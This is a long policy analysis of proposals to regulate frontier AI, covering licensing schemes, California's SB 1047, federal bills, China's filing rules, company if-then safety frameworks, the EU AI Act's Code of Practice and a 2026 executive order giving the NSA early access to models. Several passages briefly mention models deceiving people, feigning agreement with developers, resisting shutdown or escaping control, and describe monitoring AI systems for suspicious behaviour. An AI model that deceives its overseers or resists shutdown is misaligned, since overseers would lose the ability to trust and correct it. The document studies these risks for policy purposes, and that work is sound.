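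Anderljung and his co-authors also thought licences could be too great a burden for the models of 2023. They considered licences justified only where there was evidence of potential large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, a condition that people who cite them in support of licensing can easily overlook. Developers now supply much of that evidence in their own announcements, but whether other approaches are inadequate is still disputed.

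The Future of Life Institute turned the idea into a four-tier scheme in 2023. The lowest tier, which includes programs that only play chess, carries no requirements. The second tier covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that aren't yet useful in practice. Their developers register with a national authority, and authorities audit the models wherever people can use them. The third tier has a compute trigger of 10²⁶ operations and a capability trigger, which is either a substantial increase in the risk of catastrophic misuse or a low level of autonomy. A national authority must approve the developer's safety plan before training, and authorities must approve a calculation showing that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level before deployment. The top tier covers models trained with 10²⁷ operations or with the potential to enable human-level AI. Their developers must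 prove mathematically to an international agency that the models meet their specifications, including alignment with human values.

No developer could meet the demands of the top two tiers today. Goemans and colleagues doubt that anyone can reliably estimate the probability of disaster from test results, and nobody knows how to prove that a large neural network is aligned with human values. The scheme would therefore in effect ban the most capable models until the science improved.

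### California's "positive safety determination"

California's Senate Bill 1047 came close to writing an inability argument into law. Its first version, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to others likely to perform as well. A developer could avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination", which required that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one.

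The bill defined hazardous capabilities by the harm they could enable, including mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or $500 million of damage from cyber-attacks on critical infrastructure. A model also qualified if it could itself cause $500 million of damage through conduct that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition included a test of uplift, which required that the harm be significantly more difficult to cause without such a model.

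The developer had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety" and allow for later changes to the model, such as extra training, new tools or the removal of its safeguards. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The developer whose hacking agent solves 13 challenges when the threshold is 14 could hardly claim that its model didn't come close, whereas a developer whose model solved 3 might have a good case. But the bill put no number on the margin, so a score of 9 or 10 would be open to dispute.

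A developer could make the determination before or after training. It could do so before training if the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than either a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or a model that already had a determination. This would help a company catching up with its rivals, but not one training the most capable model yet. That company could still train its model if it had strong security, a way to shut the model down, and a written protocol stating which test results would show that the model was safe. The protocol had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests.

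After training, the company would run the tests and could then make the determination. If the results didn't support that determination, the company had to add safeguards before release. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained that someone could use the hazardous capabilities to cause one of the listed harms. A similar prohibition applied before training.

Under the first version of SB 1047, the developer made the determination itself and sent a certificate to a new state office, without needing an official's approval. If it did so before training, it certified under penalty of perjury. The determination did not protect a developer that had ignored a weakness in its tests already found by a comparable developer or a recognised testing body. The Attorney General could then sue, and a court could fine the company up to 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour,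 or up to 30% for later violations.

Legislators weakened the determination and then removed it. In April 2024 an amended text, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), renamed it a "limited duty exemption". In another amendment, the California Legislature replaced the requirement that the developer "reasonably exclude the possibility" of hazardous capabilities with a requirement to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model lacked them. A committee of the California Assembly then proposed eliminating the exemption and requiring outside audits from 2028. Under that proposal, a developer above the compute threshold would have the same basic duties even if its model did badly on every test for dangerous capabilities. The bill would still prohibit release in cases of unreasonable risk.

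Opponents often exaggerated what the bill demanded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) lists false claims about the required confidence in a model's safety, the meaning of perjury and the range of developers affected. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that this could give the public a false sense of security. This was an objection to using compute as the trigger, and a law that relied more on measured capability would partly answer it. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, which reflects a preference for regulating uses. New York later dropped a bar on release from its RAISE Act.

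### Federal bills that would bar release

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* a year after the veto. The bill would ban the release of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless its developer took part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy. The developer would also have to give the department whatever it requested, which could include the model's code, training data and weights. The minimum fine for a violation would be $1 million a day.

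As a licensing law, the bill is less strict than it sounds, because no test result would block a release. The department would test the model, using attacks at least as strong as those expected in the real world, and give the developer a report on the risks. But the bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that did badly on every test. The bill also sets no deadline for completing the tests, so it is unclear whether the developer would have to wait for them. The developer's staff could use the model in the meantime, because the bill bars only release outside the developer's custody.

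The bill makes more sense as preparation for a licensing law. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to recommend a permanent oversight system, including licensing requirements based on what it learned from the tests. However, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to committee on the day it was introduced.

Most of the 2026 proposals would let the government stop a dangerous model without making developers ask permission first. If officials did nothing, the release would go ahead, so the burden of proof would be back on the government.

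The main example is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill. It would require audits and safety assessments, and would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* reports that Senate negotiators were also considering a power to block unsafe models, which companies could challenge in federal court.

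Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The model would have to pose a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyber-attack or its escape from control.

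The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would require companies to get authorisation from a new federal department before developing or distributing certain advanced models, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department would also have to approve each of those models before deployment. Some people who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

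| Proposal | What brings a model or company under it | What would stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | The developer's refusal to cooperate with testing |
| FRONTIER Act | The company's revenue and resources | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Being a frontier model | A federal judge's order |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Advanced or dangerous abilities | The lack of government approval |

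None of these proposals had become law by the end of November 2026, and the bills already introduced will lapse when the current Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, but Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that the form of Democrats' work on AI is still unclear. Their majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are too small to override a presidential veto without Republican votes.

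### Proposals to limit development itself

The Sanders–Casar bill also takes a stronger version of the position, which would forbid some AI systems altogether. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until the new department exists. WLRN reported that a summary in early September defined superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance, or that could dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the American government. No test could safely establish whether a system could dominate humans.

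The criteria that Crowell & Moring list from the introduced bill are much easier to test. They include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. But existing models may already meet some of them. METR estimated that AI was making AI research inside Anthropic almost twice as fast, and OpenAI's agents have broken into another company's systems. The bill could therefore ban current models if meeting any one criterion were enough, but it might not if a model had to meet all of them.

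Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors, raises a similar problem. According to Crowell & Moring, Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether the term would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and selects the best results. A legislature could define the term by a measurement, such as how much faster a research team works with the model. Without one, developers couldn't tell whether the prohibition covered their models.

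Other proposals have broader aims and specify fewer measurements. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) asked governments to agree on international limits by the end of 2026. Some of its examples concern abilities, such as self-replication without human authorisation. Others concern uses, such as giving an AI system control of nuclear weapons, which governments could ban without a capability test.

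Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised his three steps as embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. The evaluators could supply the measurements for a capability threshold, but none of the steps is itself a threshold. WLRN reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with his call, but President Trump dismissed it.

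### China's filing system

China has required a form of prior clearance since August 2023. Under its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a company must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators had registered about 300 services by the end of 2024, which shows that a government can run a filing system for chatbots on a large scale.

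However, China's system mostly tests what chatbots say. In a 2024 technical document, the country's cybersecurity standards committee told companies to draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank and get acceptable answers to at least 90%. The questions covered risks such as subversion, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The service also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions. Because these tests are run with safeguards on, a model that could help make a biological weapon might pass if it refused to discuss the subject. A harmless model would fail if its political answers were unacceptable. China's experience is therefore evidence that a government can administer prior clearance, but it provides little evidence about licensing based on dangerous capabilities.

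### What a licence would test, and who would do the testing

An agency can't license models without a standard for them to meet. Anderljung and his co-authors conceded in 2023 that no robust and comprehensive set of evaluation methods existed, and warned that rules made too early could lock in a poor understanding of the technology. Three years later Lorica, who is sceptical of new regulation, still asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough. Developers have written their own thresholds, such as "Critical" and CB-2, but ARI and its allies reject letting companies set their own safety rules.

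Supporters could begin by licensing developers based on their conduct. An agency can check whether a company guards its weights, reports incidents and gives outside testers proper access, even before anyone agrees on a pass mark for the models themselves. Such a licence would usefully show that a company was careful, but a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

They could also reply that the lack of good tests is a reason to wait. An analysis for the California Assembly quotes a warning that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk. The same passage acknowledges that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. Taken to its conclusion, this reply leads to the moratorium that Barnett and Thiergart's rule implies. That position is coherent, but it isn't much like drug regulation, where an agency can approve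 drugs because it has an accepted way to run trials.

The objection has less force when a developer admits that its model is dangerous. The agency would not need a better test to decide whether GPT-6 Astra has serious cyber abilities, because OpenAI has announced that it does. The agency would need a standard for safeguards. The problem remains for abilities that developers deny their models have, such as CB-2.

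Staffing is the other practical difficulty. Anderljung and his co-authors worry that an agency without enough experts would depend on the companies it regulates and could end up serving their interests. They suggest waiting periods before former regulators can work for those companies, rotation of staff between roles, and regular use of independent experts. These measures help only if the agency can hire experts, and Lorica expects governments to struggle with that. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) notes that the Risk Evaluation Act provides no new funding, which would make hiring harder still.

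Belfield replies that there would be few cases. He counts five to ten relevant companies, each with one or two frontier training runs a year, for a total of 5 to 20 reviews annually. That may be manageable for training, but releases are more frequent. Anthropic alone released three versions of Claude Fable between June and November 2026. An agency that reviewed every release would need a quick procedure for small updates and a way to decide which updates count as small.

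Governments could leave much of the testing to private evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would allow the government to license independent evaluators, and Anthropic's draft would let developers pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Lorica recalls that before the financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and many shaky securities got top ratings. An evaluator can have the same incentive to be lenient even if its fee is fixed, because a developer can hire somebody else next time. The first version of SB 1047 partly addressed this problem by allowing a state office to charge developers fees to cover its costs, which would have paid for public staff without letting a company choose its examiner.

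## The case for safeguards that rise with measured capability

Under a licensing law, every frontier developer would have to wait for an official's decision, even if its model turned out to be harmless. To avoid that delay, supporters of a middle position would decide in advance which abilities require which safeguards, then let developers go ahead as long as the safeguards are ready by the time a model has those abilities. The developer of a weak model would have to do little more than run some tests.

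### If-then commitments

METR introduced this idea for company safety policies in 2023, and Karnofsky, who proposed the tripwires described earlier, helped to develop it. His primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, published by the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, explains it in detail. By then Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks of this kind. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has ability X, safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays deployment or development if it needs time to prepare the safeguards.

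Karnofsky's main example is a model that can replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. He imagines an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model crosses the tripwire if its advice would give this person a substantial chance, say above 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined person from getting such advice, and must secure it well enough that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't do both should not keep the model. In practice, he notes, such a developer would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs.

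In one test Karnofsky suggests, a human expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices over a chat service while they attempt a harmless task about as hard as the dangerous one. The transcripts show where expert help matters most, and testers can turn those points into questions for real models. The experiment also checks the theory behind the threshold, because if novices still fail with an expert's help, a model that only matches the expert is less of a worry.

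Part of the appeal is political. People who expect dangerous models next year and people who think they will never arrive can support the same commitment, because it would bring in safeguards when such models appear and should cost little more than the tests if they never do. Companies can also plan for it, since they know which safeguards they must have built by the time a model nears a threshold.

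Karnofsky concedes that the approach doesn't suit harms that build up through many small incidents, which people may have to notice and correct as they go. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, argues that if people had written commitments in 2020, they would have promised to pause once models appeared to deceive people or to feign agreement with their developers' aims. It concludes that developers should pause now, because models have since done these things or come close. A threshold from 2020 might have been a bad one, and Karnofsky expected many early tests and safeguards to look ill-conceived within a year or two. But a threshold doesn't bind developers if they can always decide, once they reach it, that it was badly chosen.

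### Three thresholds, from test to consequence

Twenty companies had promised to publish safety frameworks by December 2025, and twelve had done so, according to METR's survey *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for deployment, but only nine contain capability thresholds. Nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven commit to bringing out a model's full ability in tests, and without that, a low score is weak evidence that the model lacks a capability.

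The largest developers have similar thresholds for biological weapons. The entries for OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from the policy versions in METR's survey, and Anthropic's entry comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Developer | Ability that counts | What the developer must or plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons | Keep up its ASL-3 protections against misuse and theft |
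| OpenAI ("High") | Giving novices meaningful help to create known threats | Have effective safeguards before deployment, and suitable security during development |
| Google DeepMind ("CBRN uplift level 1") | Helping attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Apply safeguards for security and deployment |

Tests may not settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, as Anthropic found. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the post announcing a rewrite of the company's framework, reports that Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests. The company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the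 safeguards anyway, as a precaution. They include classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, exemptions for trusted users, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around the restrictions.

OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys a model at its "High" capability level. At the "Critical" level, where a model could create an unprecedented kind of threat, it requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The "Critical" level therefore covers internal deployment, which a release gate would miss.

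Google DeepMind sets its thresholds by tracing the main paths to a severe outcome and identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to follow one. In 2024, however, its framework did not match particular safeguards to particular thresholds, and the Carnegie Endowment primer notes that the company chose them case by case. If a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Google DeepMind would halt deployment or development, or add measures such as more precise early-warning tests. Under that wording, it could respond to a warning by improving its tests while it continued training.

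OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all have thresholds that compare a model with a fixed baseline. OpenAI uses the tools of 2021, Google DeepMind assumes no generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline shows how much risk has built up over successive releases. Suppose a novice has a 1% chance of making a weapon without AI, and each new model adds one percentage point. The tenth model would look nearly harmless compared with the ninth, but comparing it with no AI would show that the chance had risen from 1% to 11%.

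### The pledge to pause

In its first framework, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped that unconditional promise. Anthropic now keeps two lists: safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and more demanding ones that it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. It has promised to follow the second list only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

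The main reason Anthropic gives is a collective-action problem. If one careful company paused while others went on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic also argues that no company can meet some of the higher requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has said that security strong enough to stop the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national-security agencies. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act. But ambiguous test results made a weak public case, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

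These are serious reasons, but they don't fully explain the timing. Karnofsky, writing in his own name about Anthropic's decision in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, expected the retreat from "hard commitments" to upset some people. He pointed out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to drop key promises if other developers weren't making similar ones. His 2024 primer had recommended such escape clauses. If the old policy already had an escape clause for that situation, Anthropic didn't need to remove the pledge in advance to protect itself. Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". The ambiguity of the tests is also a better argument for being cautious near a threshold, as Anthropic had already been, than for changing what happens beyond it.

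Anthropic could instead have kept the pledge and defined its higher safety levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Outsiders can also criticise an open retreat more easily than a hidden one. The company can also point to two results of the original version, the better classifiers it built because its rules required them and the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted within months.

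Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this kind of imitation a "race to the top". When recruits tell rival companies that they chose Anthropic for a responsible practice, the rivals become more interested in that practice. He admits that this works best if Anthropic leads the field, and that leading also speeds the field up. thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that even Anthropic's standards are woefully inadequate, so spreading them does not justify racing towards superintelligence. Companies may also imitate a rival that abandons a good practice.

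Karnofsky warned in 2024 that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He saw the commitments as prototypes for regulation, which he thought might become practical in about two years. On that view, the loss of the pledge strengthens the case for putting such commitments into law.

### A threshold met by forecast

One threshold in Anthropic's new policy concerns the automation of AI research, and there are two ways to meet it. Models could become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI progress at double its normal rate, and have a plausible case that automation caused much of the increase and that the trend will lead to further increases.

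Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computation each year and also get three times as much out of each operation. Their effective computation then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 each year. At double the rate, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81. Doubling researchers' productivity wouldn't necessarily achieve this, because twice the input doesn't always produce twice the progress.

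In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says that METR, which had access to the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR later estimated that progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, so the true figure could be above or below two.

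On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for its stock-market listing that the threshold had been met. Zinner notes that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on its observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true because the earlier one was about a single model, while the filing was about the company's whole research effort.

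A rule triggered by test scores would always act late, because the research behind the scores is finished by the time they reveal faster progress. Letting forecasts trigger a threshold can avoid this delay, but outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

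Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Anthropic plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for threats, including suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' goals, and outside review of its risk reports. It planned, too, to get better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the corresponding goal, for its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, as completed on 6 October, ahead of its January deadline, based on Anthropic's own assessment.

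The industry-wide list for the same threshold is much more demanding. A developer should make a strong argument that its controls would stop even a malicious employee with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, from using its models to cause a catastrophe.

Amodei announced two delays at the end of November. Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short for a danger this large. Researchers can also keep using the previous model during the wait, which makes the measure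 weaker than it looks. Amodei describes both measures as experiments, and the policy did not set either delay in advance.

### The European Union's version

The European Union has put a form of this idea into law. Article 51 of its AI Act applies the label "systemic risk" to general-purpose models with high-impact capabilities, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The test is capability, but the law presumes that a model meets it if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

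Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The provider may argue that, exceptionally, the model presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics, but the provider bears the burden of proof. If the Commission finds the argument poorly supported, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk.

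Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model that makes excellent videos but can't write working code or answer advanced science questions. The company would have a plausible inability argument. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to make one for their newest models, since both have announced that those models have dangerous abilities. It is unclear whether any provider has rebutted the presumption.

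Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act leaves most of the detail to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Companies must show that they comply, either by signing the Code or by other means.

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires each signatory to define measurable, capability-based tiers for every systemic risk it identifies, though it may add other criteria, such as estimates of risk. At least one tier must lie above anything the model has reached, according to the text quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. This prevents a company from running out of thresholds. Anthropic had left its higher safety levels largely undefined, and a signatory in that position would have to define the next tier.

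Signatories must also leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and safeguards. The developer in the earlier hacking example did this by setting its threshold at 14 when apprentices solved 18. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risks acceptable.

The Code lets a provider skip some steps, such as outside evaluation, if a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. To qualify, the new model must create no materially different path to harm, score no higher on simple benchmarks and have no known change in design or safeguards that would increase the risk. The first version of California's SB 1047 contained a similar comparison.

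Before putting a model on the European market, a signatory must send the Commission's AI Office a report, much like a safety case, that explains why the risks are acceptable. But the signatory doesn't need the office's approval before release, so this is not a licensing system.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still binds it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are a few months old, so it is too early to tell how strictly the Commission will judge companies' own tiers.

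### Rules or principles

A legislature that wants safeguards to rise with capability must decide how specific its requirements should be. It could adopt a principle, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", or a rule that names the exact test a developer must run. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe the trade-off in *From Principles to Rules*. A specific rule is easier for developers to understand and cheaper for regulators to enforce, but it soon goes out of date and can encourage box-ticking. A principle adapts better but creates uncertainty and is more expensive to enforce.

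They recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside experts closely monitor how companies apply them, and quickly building up the regulators' expertise. The requirements should probably become more specific over time. The EU's approach falls between principles and specific rules. The duty to reduce systemic risk is a principle, and the Code adds a procedure, but each company still defines its own risk tiers.

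Their advice depends on the assumptions that AI risks are changing quickly and that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, even though developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. They also assume that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires. This last assumption is plausible for a company as large as Google but less so for a small newcomer. If these assumptions are wrong, more detailed rules may be better.

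Anthropic's framework has moved in the opposite direction from the one Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to take. It began with fixed safety levels, but Anthropic now recommends that developers across the industry make "a strong argument" that a model is safe. Anthropic admits that developers may have very different ideas of good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate, but until they can, it judges its own.

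A detailed rule would also remove part of the ambiguity that troubled Anthropic. If a law required the safeguards at a score of 14, people could still argue about whether 14 was dangerous, but a company with that score would have to apply the safeguards in the meantime.

### Who should write the thresholds

Companies wrote most of the thresholds now in use and can change them. Anthropic's framework went through nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Frequent revision can be in good faith, since early thresholds were guesses and never correcting them would be worse. A change is much more suspicious when it comes just as a model approaches the old limit. Publishing the frameworks helps outsiders tell these cases apart. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds.

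Under the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, developers should set their thresholds with input from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend that many groups deliberate on the thresholds, with generous safety margins to allow for poor data. They also object that a focus on dangerous abilities misses harms such as large-scale discrimination. Those harms don't depend on a model reaching the frontier, so they probably need separate rules.

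Amodei now wants a government agency to write the thresholds. His November essay calls for a law blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He would also make developers wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. That is at least four times as long as Anthropic's own wait. The proposal goes further than the company's earlier draft bill, which would have required the government to persuade a judge before halting a model.

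Amodei's essay gives no values for the thresholds. An agency that set them would face the same uncertain test results as Anthropic, and companies would dispute any cautious reading that blocked a release. The law would need to state what a developer must do when tests can't show whether its model has crossed a threshold. It could require the safeguards until the developer shows that they are unnecessary, an approach Anthropic took voluntarily in 2025. Or it could wait for proof of danger, but then the safeguards might come after the ability they were meant to contain.

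## The case for review by national-security agencies

Amodei wants a government agency to write the capability thresholds. Supporters of national-security review think the right agencies already exist: those that track foreign hackers and defend government networks. They argue that only the state knows who is planning attacks, what secret methods the attackers have and where the country's systems are weakest, so it should see the most capable models first and give defenders a head start. They think it could arrange this directly with developers, without a licensing law.

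National-security agencies plausibly know things about cyber-attacks that AI developers don't. Goemans and colleagues warned that developers may overlook methods of attack that governments keep secret. A spy agency could test a model on software flaws that only the agency knows about, or on copies of networks that no AI company is allowed to see.

The case for giving defenders a head start arose from Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Models like it can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders can fix them, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. Anthropic held back the public release and gave a preview to 150 key players in cyber defence so they could start fixing the flaws.

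Defenders have to use such a head start quickly. Schneier on Security's *The Anthropic “Fable” Saga Proves* (2026) assumes that other frontier models are no more than a few months behind Anthropic's, and open-source models less than a year behind. If a new model finds 1,200 flaws in software that power companies use, engineers who can fix 40 a day will finish in a month, but at 10 a day they will still have 900 left. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can make a population immune to a new disease in a month.

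### Executive Order 14409

In May 2026 President Trump rejected a draft order hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. The draft would have given the government access to new models for up to 90 days. On 2 June he signed a version that allows up to 30 days. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had reportedly led the opposition to the draft, said the shorter period would let companies take part without delaying their releases.

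The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns only the cyber abilities of models. Section 3 gave a group of agencies 60 days to set up this procedure:

1. The agencies develop a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and choose the threshold at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, decides whether a model is above the threshold, after consulting other officials.
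3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, pointed out in a post quoted by Breaking Defense that a company can't refuse the label even if it declines to join the programme.

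The order sets a threshold but no standard that a model must meet before release. If a model is alarmingly good at hacking, the order provides for government access and a choice of partners, but it gives nobody the power to block the model's release. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", according to Tech Policy Press, but section 3(c) rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. A developer that disputes its designation can't sue under the order, because section 5(c) gives no one enforceable rights against the government.

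Dean Ball, the main drafter of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, opposed the order. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*, by thezvi, quotes him asking what the intelligence agencies could do in 30 days to make a model safer. They could probably do very little to the model, but they could help protect the targets of attacks that use it. Section 2 of the order creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directs the government's civilian cyber agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. In the earlier calculation of cyber disasters, these measures would lower q, the chance that an attack with the model succeeds.

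The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has a reason to keep some of the flaws it finds secret. The order doesn't specify which flaws the agency must pass on for repair.

### What the 30 days come before

Under the order, the government would see models for up to 30 days before their release to other trusted partners, as the Council on Foreign Relations reported. Much of the press reported instead that the 30 days came before public release. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, for example, described a programme for sharing models "before they are released to the public".

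Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long the partners may have a model to themselves. If a developer hands over a model on 1 March, the partners can have it by 31 March, but the public might wait until April or November, or never get it. The author fears that large AI companies would welcome this arrangement because they could shape the rules with the White House and keep smaller rivals out.

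The start of the process is just as vague. Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, welcomed the cut from 90 days to 30 and the rejection of licensing. But he noted that the government has no firm deadline for deciding whether a model is covered, or for giving its views on the partners. Officials could use those gaps to favor some companies over others. Sacks's claim that the order won't delay releases is therefore true only if officials decide quickly and the partners' exclusive access is short.

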